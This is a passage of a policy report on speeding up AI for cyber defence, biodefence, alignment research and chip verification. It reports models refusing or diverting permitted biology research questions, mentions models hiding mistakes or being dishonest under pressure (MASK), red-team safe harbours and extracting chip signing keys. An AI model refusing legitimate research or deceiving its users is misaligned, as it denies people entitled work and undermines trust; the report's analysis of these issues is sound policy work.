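AI models have become very good at finding software flaws. Their score on CyberGym, an academic test, rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026 (Anthropic, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Anthropic has used its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on a few volunteers, and publishes a running record of the results. By late May, reviewers had confirmed 1,726 flaws as real, but project maintainers had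 patched only 97, as The Next Web reported.

The security company VulnCheck examined the ledger again in November, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The table combines VulnCheck's figures with the number of reports awaiting repair from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

| Anthropic's ledger, early November 2026 | Number | Share of all findings |
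|---|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 | 12.8% |
| Duplicates | 1,654 | 4.4% |
| Withdrawn | 419 | 1.1% |
| Marked fixed | 217 | 0.6% |

The 0.6 per cent figure is unfair to maintainers because it counts flaws that nobody has told them about. Of the roughly 5,100 findings that Anthropic had reported or marked fixed, about 4 per cent were fixed, which is still very low.

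Findings wait in two separate queues, one at Anthropic for validation and one at the open-source projects for fixes. Anthropic had manually reviewed about 6,000 findings in six months, or 1,000 a month, but since September its models have added about 6,000 a month. Anthropic describes its human capacity to validate findings as the bottleneck. Open-source maintainers fixed only 15 flaws between September and early November. At that rate, they would need more than 50 years to deal with the reports they already have.

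It probably won't take that long, because Anthropic may be slow to record some repairs and maintainers can start with the most serious flaws. But giving more people access to the model would lengthen both queues unless the new users also validate or repair what they find.

VulnCheck is also unimpressed by the quality of the findings. It traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of this year's total, and found evidence that attackers had exploited only two. That low number is hard to interpret, because the flaws may not have been very important, or defenders may have used their early access as intended and repaired the important ones before attackers noticed them.

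Curl, a program that much of the internet uses to transfer data, is a more worrying case. Its maintainers had to read 34 published reports and, according to VulnCheck, decided that 19 of them did not describe vulnerabilities. Anthropic, however, says that 94.2 per cent of its findings are real. Both figures could be correct if many of the reports described real bugs that posed no security risk, or if curl is unusual.

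The ledger leaves out much of the good Glasswing may have done. In *Glasswing*, a German analysis of VulnCheck's criticism, Cornelißen (2026) points out that the ledger covers only the open-source flaws Anthropic reports itself. When Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly repairs a flaw in its own software, the ledger doesn't show it. There are signs that this happened on a large scale. Anthropic said in May that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Oracle also moved from quarterly to monthly patches.

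But even Microsoft, one of the richest partners, struggled to fix the many flaws found through Glasswing fast enough, and in mid-May dozens of its engineers and managers met to discuss them (ProPublica's *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026)). A volunteer who maintains a program in the evenings could not match Microsoft's pace without help.

OpenAI's published results look much better than Anthropic's, but OpenAI chose its examples for a product launch, while Anthropic's ledger includes its failures. According to Johnson, GPT-6 found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser, wrote exploits for 948 flaws in Linux and found a critical flaw in the compression tool Brotli. Johnson reports that the owners had patched all of these flaws, but Firefox and Linux have far more engineers than most open-source projects.

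OpenAI may have one advantage because its Codex Security tool proposes repairs for the flaws it finds, and a maintainer can usually check a good repair faster than write one. OpenAI says the tool had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws by April.

Reports of unrepaired flaws are dangerous because they could leak. In the earlier example of the flaw-finding tool, a leak left defenders worse off unless software makers had repaired 70 of the 100 flaws. Only about 4 per cent of the reported open-source flaws are marked fixed, so a leak of the rest would greatly help attackers. The Congressional Research Service similarly warns that, under the order, federal systems full of sensitive threat data could become a target. The clearinghouse should therefore keep full details only as long as someone needs them to repair the flaw.

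### Help with using the tools

Several organisations have concluded that access alone is not enough. IAPS expects the order's effect to depend on how well agencies and companies coordinate, and on where the government sets the threshold for covered models. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the government share guidelines on defence and help companies decide which flaws to patch first. It also recommends that every business that uses software strengthen its defences within months.

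OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for defenders, and aims for them to use it within six months. Priority goes to water utilities, electricity operators, local governments and others with small security teams. In a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares threat information among state and local bodies, OpenAI will help public-sector and water-system defenders confirm their findings and coordinate repairs. OpenAI has not yet published results. Much of the $1 billion is the retail value of its own products, so the commitment may cost the company much less.

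Many hospitals and utilities cannot run these models. TechInformed explains that they would have to rely on managed security providers, companies that look after other organisations' networks. One well-staffed provider could protect hundreds of small hospitals, and OpenAI would have to vet only the provider. But an attacker who broke into the provider could reach all those hospitals at once. Attackers already use this route. In one security company's data, abuse of the remote-management tools that such providers use accounted for 26 per cent of detections on computers and other devices. A provider should therefore meet stricter security requirements than a single hospital, and should need each hospital's separate permission before running a simulated attack on it.

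Open-source maintainers need a different kind of help. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans only the projects that sign up. This is an improvement because maintainers can decide whether they have time for the results. VulnCheck objects that the service also shifts the work of validating those results onto maintainers. Anthropic could answer much of this criticism by sending a tested fix with each report and letting maintainers limit the number of reports they receive each month.

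The government could require trusted partners that want to renew their access to report how many serious flaws they have found, how many they have repaired and how long the repairs took. Officials would have to allow for difficult cases, such as a hospital scanner that engineers cannot take offline, and should not reward partners for trivial repairs. A partner that kept finding flaws much faster than anyone could fix them would get help with repairs before it got a stronger model.

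## Fast tracks for AI in biodefence

Biodefence, meaning protection against natural and deliberate outbreaks of disease, faces stricter requirements than cyber defence. A security team can install a software patch soon after it is ready, but a new drug has to go through human trials and then regulatory review. AI only sometimes has to meet such requirements itself. Companies can use it to design medical countermeasures, such as drugs or vaccines against an epidemic. It can also be part of a regulated product, such as a diagnostic. Using AI to monitor for outbreaks or screen DNA orders mostly needs no approval.

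### What needs approval

When a company uses AI to design an antibody, the FDA has to approve the antibody but not the AI. The agency's draft guidance on AI evidence excludes drug discovery, as Hogan Lovells' *FDA unveils long-awaited guidance on AI use* notes. The use of AI in design would therefore be a poor basis for a fast track. An antibody taken from a survivor's blood may protect people just as well, and officials should give both the same priority.

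AI that reads chest scans for signs of a new disease is a medical device. If it resembles a device already on the market, the developer can ask the FDA to clear it as equivalent, and the agency aims to decide within 90 days. For a new kind of device with low or moderate risk, the target is 150 days. Neither target includes the time a developer spends answering questions. If the software takes six months to build, review accounts for between a third and just under half of the time before the software can go on sale.

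The authorisation requirement did harm in February 2020 by delaying coronavirus testing. On 4 February the government declared that the new coronavirus justified emergency authorisation of tests, and the FDA then expected laboratories to get authorisation before using their own tests. Many laboratories could not get the government's official test to work. On 29 February the agency let qualified laboratories start testing while they prepared their applications. In March it went further and let companies sell antibody tests without authorisation. Many inaccurate tests reached the market, and the FDA tightened the rules in May.

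AI tools for outbreak detection and DNA screening generally don't need a regulator's permission. A health department can use AI to look for unusual patterns in sewage samples, and a company that makes DNA to order can use it to spot dangerous requests. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) counts DNA screening among the gaps in US rules. A law requiring screening would probably help screening tools more than a fast track would, because it would give DNA makers a reason to buy them. Biological monitoring also needs a budget, and *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats its financing and governance as a problem in its own right.

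| Use of AI | Gate | Rough share of the delay caused by the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a drug during an emergency | Emergency use authorisation of the drug | 10–15% |
| Diagnostic software | Device clearance, or emergency use authorisation | A third to just under a half |
| Outbreak detection and DNA screening | Usually none | Close to zero |

The first estimate comes from the antibody timeline below.

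### The existing US routes

The United States already has several fast tracks for countermeasures. The quickest is emergency use authorisation, which lets people use a product before the FDA has approved it:

1. *A cabinet secretary identifies a threat.* It can be biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear, and it need not have caused an emergency yet.
2. *The health secretary declares that the threat justifies emergency authorisations.* The declaration covers a type of product, such as diagnostics or drugs.
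3. *The developer sends its evidence to the FDA.* The disease has to be serious or life-threatening. The agency must find it reasonable to believe that the product may be effective, and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. There must also be no adequate, approved and available alternative.
4. *The FDA sets conditions.* It can limit who receives the product and require doctors to report side effects, and it can revoke the authorisation if the evidence changes.

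"May be effective" is a much lower standard than the substantial evidence that ordinary approval requires. The FDA will also review a developer's data before any emergency begins, similar to the rolling review described earlier.

Some threats are too rare or too dangerous for a normal trial. Researchers can't ethically give volunteers anthrax to test a drug, for example. Since 2002 the FDA has been able to approve products against such threats on animal data. The developer has to explain how the disease causes harm and how the product prevents it. The developer normally also has to show the benefit in more than one species whose response should predict the human one, using a measure that matters to patients, usually survival. There must be enough data to choose a human dose, and volunteers still take the product so researchers can check its safety.

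Approval based on animal data isn't necessarily quick. The developer of raxibacumab, an antibody against anthrax, applied in May 2009. In November, the FDA asked for more evidence, and it approved the drug in December 2012. But the government had begun stockpiling the drug in 2009, so the country had a supply before approval. For a product that only the government buys, the government's decision to purchase can matter more than the FDA's approval.

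Two other FDA designations help developers of both ordinary drugs and countermeasures. Fast Track designation is for drugs that could address an unmet need in a serious disease, and laboratory or animal data can be enough to qualify. It brings more meetings with the agency and rolling review. Breakthrough designation requires early evidence from patients that the drug is substantially better than existing treatments. It brings the same benefits, plus intensive advice from senior staff. Neither designation lowers the standard for approval. The FDA has 60 days to answer a request for either, longer than it took to authorise the first COVID-19 antibody. The medical countermeasure voucher, which sped up the review of a different drug, is no longer available to new products.

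### Evidence produced by AI

Companies also use AI to produce the evidence itself, for instance to predict side effects or analyse a trial. The FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, published in January 2025, covers when the agency should trust such evidence. In June 2026 the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still referred companies to that draft, although the agency's drug centre had seen a significant increase in applications with AI components.

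The draft sets out a seven-step process, which Sterne Kessler's *AI IP Year in Review* calls a risk-based credibility framework. The company states the question it wants to answer, defines the AI model's role in answering it, and assesses the risk. It then plans tests of the model, runs them, records the results, and decides whether the model is good enough for that role.

Risk depends on how much a decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong answer would do. Suppose a company uses an AI model to predict the highest safe dose of an antibody. If it uses the prediction only to choose which dose to try first in animals, the risk is low, because the animal study will expose a mistake. If the prediction replaces the animal study, a mistake could injure the first volunteers, and the company needs much stronger evidence that the model works.

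That second use is becoming more realistic. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing for antibodies and some other drugs, partly by accepting computer models of toxicity. Clear final guidance on such models could save a developer several weeks before human trials begin, which may be more than a quicker review would save.

### An antibody against a new virus

Eli Lilly's bamlanivimab, an antibody against COVID-19, is a useful baseline because conventional methods produced it quickly. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. AbCellera, a Canadian company working with Lilly, received a blood sample from a recovered patient on 25 February. Lilly had begun its first human trial by 1 June, had requested emergency authorisation by 7 October and received it on 9 November.

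The table compares that record with a hypothetical AI-designed antibody.

| Stage | Lilly, 2020 | AI design | AI design and faster review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a survivor's blood | 6 weeks | None | None |
| Finding or designing the antibody, checking its safety and making the first batch | 14 weeks | 11 weeks | 11 weeks |
| Human trials | 18 weeks | 17 weeks | 17 weeks |
| Emergency authorisation | 5 weeks | 5 weeks | 2 weeks |
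| Total | 43 weeks | 33 weeks | 30 weeks |

The AI columns are guesses that assume AI saves three weeks of laboratory work and a week of trial planning and analysis. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported in April that no fully AI-designed drug had yet got through the final stage of trials.

The largest time saving comes from starting earlier. Designers could begin with the published genome instead of waiting for a patient to recover, if they can identify which part of the virus to target. After that, progress depends mostly on work with cells, animals and patients. Manufacturers grow antibodies in living cells, which have to multiply before anyone can make a batch. A trial needs people who have caught the virus and enough time to see whether they get better. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that much of the work of speeding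 up drug development from start to finish involves policy and operational bottlenecks more than core scientific capabilities.

Review took five of the 43 weeks in 2020, or about 12 per cent. If AI shortens the other stages, the same five weeks become 15 per cent of the total, which makes the case for faster review somewhat stronger, although cutting review to two weeks would still save only three weeks.

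Lilly also began large-scale manufacturing before it knew whether the antibody worked. Waiting for the results could add months, so a government that wants speed should be ready to pay for doses it may have to throw away. Even with that head start, the first US order was for 300,000 doses when the country was recording more than 100,000 cases a day. Hospitals then struggled to use the doses they had, because patients needed an infusion soon after they fell ill and staff and space were short. In early January 2021, most of the antibody doses delivered to hospitals were still unused.

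In April 2021, five months after authorising the antibody bamlanivimab, the FDA revoked the authorisation for using it alone because new variants resisted it. AI might design a replacement in days, but the replacement would need its own trials and review. The FDA has already found one way to shorten this process. In March 2024 it authorised pemivibart, an antibody for preventing COVID-19, largely by comparing how well recipients' blood neutralised the virus with results from an earlier antibody that had worked in trials. A similar comparison could cut much of the 17 weeks of trials, but it requires an earlier antibody, so it would not help with the first drug against a new virus.

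### AI models that refuse to help

A laboratory designing an antibody may face a different obstacle on its first day, because the AI model may refuse to help. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the company blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker one. Researchers quickly objected, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. HLTH (2026) reported that Anthropic limited Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to Glasswing participants and selected biology researchers.

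Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that a more precise filter had cut these diversions by about 85 per cent. The change mainly helped clinicians and people asking about their health or coursework. Fable 5 still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, subjects an antibody designer would ask about. Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development.

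SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* found a similar effect in its tests of biological ability. Some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their safeguards make them refuse the riskier tasks. Scores still trend upwards overall, even when refusals count against a model.

*BioTIER* (2026), a set of test questions for measuring what AI models refuse, also proposes three levels of access. Developers would remove the most dangerous material from training data, and their models would refuse requests for it from nearly everyone. Verified scientists under institutional oversight could ask about a second category, with tighter limits on the most dangerous pathogens. Harmless material would be open to all. The paper notes that methods for verifying users by their institution exist in neighbouring fields, but that nobody has systematically used them for AI biosecurity.

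### Vetted access for life scientists

Developers have started to build such schemes. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating one of its products as highly capable in biology and added stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* concedes that these safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". The program offers selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocks anything associated with weapons. In April 2026, the company released GPT-Rosalind, its most capable model for life sciences, to a limited group. OpenAI's *Request access* asks applicants to show that they do legitimate scientific research.

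| Scheme | Who can qualify | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's special access programme | Selected institutions that already have a service agreement | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations whose research fits their mission | OpenAI's mainline models for approved work, including countermeasures |
| GPT-Rosalind research preview | Institutions doing beneficial research with strong security | OpenAI's most capable life-science model |
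| OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense | Developers of biodefence tools in any country | Sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind and help with launching the tool |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |

The conditions can be demanding. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* combines three of the five possible bases of eligibility: identity, purpose and conditions of use. The terms cover background checks where appropriate, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The organisation has to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. It also has to pay for harm to third parties if somebody uses its access in breach of the terms, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion.

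A national laboratory probably has most of these arrangements already, but a university group of five people may not. A clause that lets the developer cut off access without notice is also a serious weakness if the group is responding to an outbreak. A government fast track could require the developer to give a reason and allow a quick appeal, while still letting it suspend a suspicious account first.

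There is little evidence yet of what the schemes have achieved. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* named its first partners in May 2026. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was examining whether the model could help it choose better countermeasure candidates, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory planned to use it to screen enzymes. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, wants to develop vaccines against new epidemic threats within 100 days. These are sensible choices, but they show what defenders hope to do with the model, not finished countermeasures.

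Anthropic later worked with the US government to set up a scheme for access to its strongest models, and had begun enrolling participants by late August, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. Applicants to its rare disease grant programme could also seek exemptions from the biology filters (Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants*). Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) described partnerships in October with six organisations, including the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. That work aims at new medicines in general, so it is only indirect evidence about biodefence.

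AI companies should vet defenders before an outbreak. In the antibody timeline, AI saved four weeks of work once the project had started. A laboratory that spent four weeks getting access to the model would lose that entire saving. Public-health laboratories and vaccine developers could hold standing approval, renewed each year, with a tested login and a contact at the AI company.

### Hazardous data

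The problem extends beyond general-purpose models to specialised ones that scientists train on genetic sequences and laboratory results. These models usually cannot refuse a request because they cannot assess the user's intent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that outside controls, such as limits on access and data, have to provide most of the protection. Axios reported that an international group of over 100 scientists wants stricter limits on the sensitive biological data that AI developers can use for training.

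A blanket ban on sharing dual-use pathogen data would also stop vaccine researchers from using it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes sorting data into Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter controls at each higher level. At the managed access level, the data's custodians would log who uses it, limit the rate of requests and look for unusual behaviour. Researchers would work with sensitive data inside a trusted research environment, a secure computing system run by a custodian. They would sign an agreement limiting them to public-interest projects, and some environments would also require biosecurity training.

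This could become a fast track if the custodian approved a laboratory once and then let it start new defensive projects by filing a brief notice. It would not be a complete safeguard. In tests described in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, researchers could often get a protein model to reconstruct known hazardous proteins even though its developers had removed sensitive sequences from the training data.

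### Shared methods

The main objection to these fast tracks is that designing a vaccine and designing a pathogen require some of the same knowledge. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Someone with bad intentions can describe dangerous work as ordinary research, and an AI filter has only that description to assess.

Vetting users does not fully prevent misuse, because the people best able to misuse a biodefence model are trained scientists. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026)). Gounder counts five cases and stresses that Anthropic acted voluntarily. The cases do not prove that anyone wanted to build a weapon, but a check of professional credentials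 alone might have let all five through.

Timing also favours the attacker, who does not need a trial or a regulator's permission. If AI saved both sides three weeks of design work, the defender would still have months of testing ahead, and nearly all of the gain could go to the attacker.

Supporters of access reply that denying it to defenders also does harm. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's potential to expand the solutions deserves at least as much attention as its threat to biosecurity. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* lists privileged access to leading models for defenders among the proposed priorities, alongside AI surveillance for pathogens and faster validation of new biosecurity tools.

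Much of biodefence does not share methods with attack. An attacker would learn very little from a model that forecasts hospital admissions, spots an outbreak in sewage data or helps engineers place air filters. The same is true of help with trial paperwork and with most manufacturing problems. OpenAI's biodefence scheme covers several of these uses, including early detection and epidemiological modelling. Developers could already give any verified health body access to models for these uses, with light checks.

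Designing countermeasures needs more caution, and the objection justifies strict conditions there. A developer could limit a vetted laboratory to a named project, keep the model on its own servers and have a biologist review unusual requests. The developer could also let the laboratory design antibodies against a virus but block requests to alter the virus itself. That rule would also block some legitimate vaccine research, and those scientists would have to apply for an exception and wait for a person to review it.

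## Fast tracks for alignment research tools and verification technology

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Verification means checking what an AI developer or a state has done without trusting its word. Faster approval would do little for alignment tools, because they seldom need approval. Verification technology faces more regulatory barriers, mainly export licences for chips and rules that protect secret information.

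Suppose a researcher writes a test that shows when an AI model is hiding its mistakes, and wants to try it on an assistant that hospitals use to summarise patient records. No regulator has to approve the test, and the researcher can publish it as soon as it works. But the company that makes the assistant can sue the researcher for probing the model, or close their account. It may also refuse to reveal how the model works inside, and the experiments may need more computing power than a university can afford. The closest equivalent to a fast track for this researcher is standing permission to test, with access to models and computing power.

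### Europe's research exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development on a system before it goes on the market. The researcher's test should therefore be exempt as long as it remains a research tool.

The second exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. For example, software that decides which emergency patients to treat first is high-risk under the Act, so a developer that wants to test it in those conditions outside a regulatory sandbox must send the national authority a plan. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test can normally go ahead for up to six months, with one possible extension.

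The exemptions remove duties that researchers would otherwise owe to the government, but they do not give researchers any right to examine a company's model, which is usually harder to get.

### Legal protection for testers

Security researchers have faced a similar problem for decades, because looking for a flaw in someone else's computer can be a crime. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith.

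Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that the protection has no effect on civil claims, so a company can still sue. The protection also may not cover much alignment research, because a model that hides its mistakes, for example, is untrustworthy but does not necessarily have a security flaw.

Researchers then sought a copyright exemption in 2024 to study the trustworthiness of AI systems. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes it unlawful to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software, but the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions every three years. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Copyright Office must consult, supported the idea.

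Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, recommended against the proposed exemption for AI security research. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she accepted that trustworthy AI matters but found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from Section 1201. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quoted another official as saying the decision was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy".

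The refusal disappointed researchers, but Perlmutter's reasoning helps to identify the obstacle. If a company can close a researcher's account, an exemption from copyright law does not restore access. The next regular opportunity to request an exemption is in 2027, but a better-drafted request would not solve that problem.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that AI companies voluntarily make two commitments to researchers who test their models in good faith and follow the usual practices for disclosing flaws. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue them for this work. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to close their accounts for it. The most important condition is that companies must not be the only judges of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. Otherwise a company could withdraw protection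 from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adopts much of this. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with fewer safeguards. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who meet listed conditions, such as leaving users' confidential data alone and following the company's disclosure policy. Each company still chooses the evaluators, using criteria it publishes. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it.

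A safe harbour for testers could also protect criminals, because someone collecting ways around a model's safeguards for criminal use would send many of the same requests as an honest tester. Companies could reduce this risk by registering testers in advance and briefly suspending suspicious accounts while an outside panel reviews them. This would be slower than a blanket promise of protection, but an honest researcher whose account was suspended would lose days of work rather than the whole project.

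### Access to models and computing power

Legal protection is of little use to researchers who cannot run their experiments. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million, offering grants of up to £1 million and free cloud computing. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's public models for alignment problems, after relaxing some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Companies can evidently arrange such access quickly when they want to, but an exchange between two large rivals does not help a university group.

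The vetted-access schemes of 2026 mostly serve security teams and life scientists. A researcher studying whether models deceive their users may also need a model with its safeguards lifted, but fits neither group well. The companies running these schemes could add a category for alignment research while keeping the model on their own servers.

Some experiments require access to a model's weights or internal activity, not just its replies. Researchers can get this access from open-weight models without anyone's permission, but the behaviour that worries them may appear only in the strongest closed models.

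### When safety research makes models more capable

An alignment method can improve safety and also make a model easier to sell. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, led by Paul Christiano, published a way of training AI on human feedback. People compare two examples of the system's behaviour and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the system then trains to get high scores from that model. The team taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 comparisons and no formula for a good backflip.

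OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 its human raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach and set off a commercial race.

Critics conclude that a safety technique helped bring dangerous AI closer. Christiano replied in 2023 that simpler methods, such as training on examples of good answers, worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted human feedback anyway. He is probably right that somebody would have done it before long, but that does not settle the question, because a fast track is meant to change the timing. The technique had a large spillover, in the sense used earlier.

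Officials therefore need a way to tell safety progress from general progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks do this. They gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and logic. The score is the single combination of results that best separates the models, and it explains about 71 per cent of the variation between them. They then measured the correlation between the models' ranks on capability and their ranks on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

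| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions, also used in research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
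| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore behaved like tests of capability. A developer could train a larger model, score higher on both and advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

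A test result can depend as much on how researchers measure a property as on the property itself. Across language models, one common measure of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, while another had only 20.1 per cent. An applicant allowed to choose the measure could probably pick one that gave a favourable result.

The study is a limited basis for an eligibility test. It compared different models, so it does not show what happens when a developer adds a particular safety method to one model. A benchmark with a high correlation can still measure something important, since a hospital is better off with an assistant that makes fewer mistakes, whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

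The finding has influenced later tests. In 2025 Ren and another group released MASK, which measures honesty separately from accuracy. It uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

A regulator could apply the same idea to a single product by testing a model with and without it. Suppose existing models tend to score five points higher on a safety test for each extra point of capability, and a new method raises a model's capability by one point and its safety score by eight. Five of those eight points would be expected from the capability gain alone, so the method itself is credited with three. If the safety score had risen by only five points, the applicant would not have shown any safety benefit beyond that expected from greater capability.

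Most alignment tools have no approval process to speed up, so a fast track should instead give them public money and computing power. This support should go to methods that make models safer but no more useful, or slightly less useful, because companies may neglect them. Methods that also make models more useful will find commercial backers without help.

### Checking where chips are

Verification technology has a more immediate customer, the US government, which restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips to China and wants to stop smuggling. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion of servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik. BIS, the export control agency, has too few resources to follow chips through every intermediary, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export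 control battleground*.

A chip can help to prove its own location. A trusted server at a known address sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds. The server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond and have to travel both ways, so

maximum distance = 100 km × reply time in milliseconds.

If a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia replies to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is within 200 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. To fake a nearby location, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and put it in another device near the server.

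Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, already has software of this kind. Its Fleet Intelligence system covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server data as well as signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that locations are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether chips are in Malaysia or China, but not which of two data centres in the same city has them.

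A smuggled chip may stop responding, but so may a legitimate chip that is offline for repairs. Suppose 100 of 100,000 chips have been smuggled and no longer respond, and another 1,000 are offline for repairs on a given day. Only one in 11 unresponsive chips would be smuggled, so inspectors would still have to investigate. Waiting a month would rule out most of the chips under repair, but it would also give the smugglers a month's head start.

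A chip's location also does not show who is using it. Chinese companies have rented advanced chips in other countries over the internet. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a BIS rule that closed much of that route in November 2026. Overseas data centres now need a licence to supply firms based in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance, equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Enforcing the rule requires customer records, which location checks cannot provide.

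### Checking what chips are doing

An agreement to limit AI development would need evidence about what chips are doing as well as where they are. Some chips can already sign a statement listing the software they have loaded. An inspector can then check the signature against the manufacturer's records. In principle, this could show that a data centre was running a hospital assistant rather than training a more powerful model. A working system would also need reliable logs of past activity.

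The weak point is that the party under inspection owns the building and so has physical access to the chips. In October 2025, a team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue showed that someone with such access could extract the signing keys from secure Intel and AMD processors using equipment costing under $1,000. The attacker could then undermine the same kind of proof from Nvidia's chips. Tamper-evident hardware is meant to expose such attacks. For example, the manufacturer might seal the chip and its memory in a case that visibly breaks, or erases the key, when anyone opens it. Inspectors would still need to visit and examine the seals.

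Secure inspection applies similar methods to an AI model that its developer wants to keep secret. The developer loads the encrypted model into a sealed machine, and the inspector loads encrypted tests. After both verify that the machine is running the agreed software, they give it their decryption keys. The machine runs the tests and outputs only the result, such as whether the model can help with a biological weapon, so the inspector can't copy the model and the developer doesn't see the tests.

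When the tests are secret, as the NSA's benchmark for cyber models is, officials must first accredit the machine to hold classified material. If two governments are involved, each has to satisfy itself that the equipment will not leak that government's secrets or misreport the other side's.

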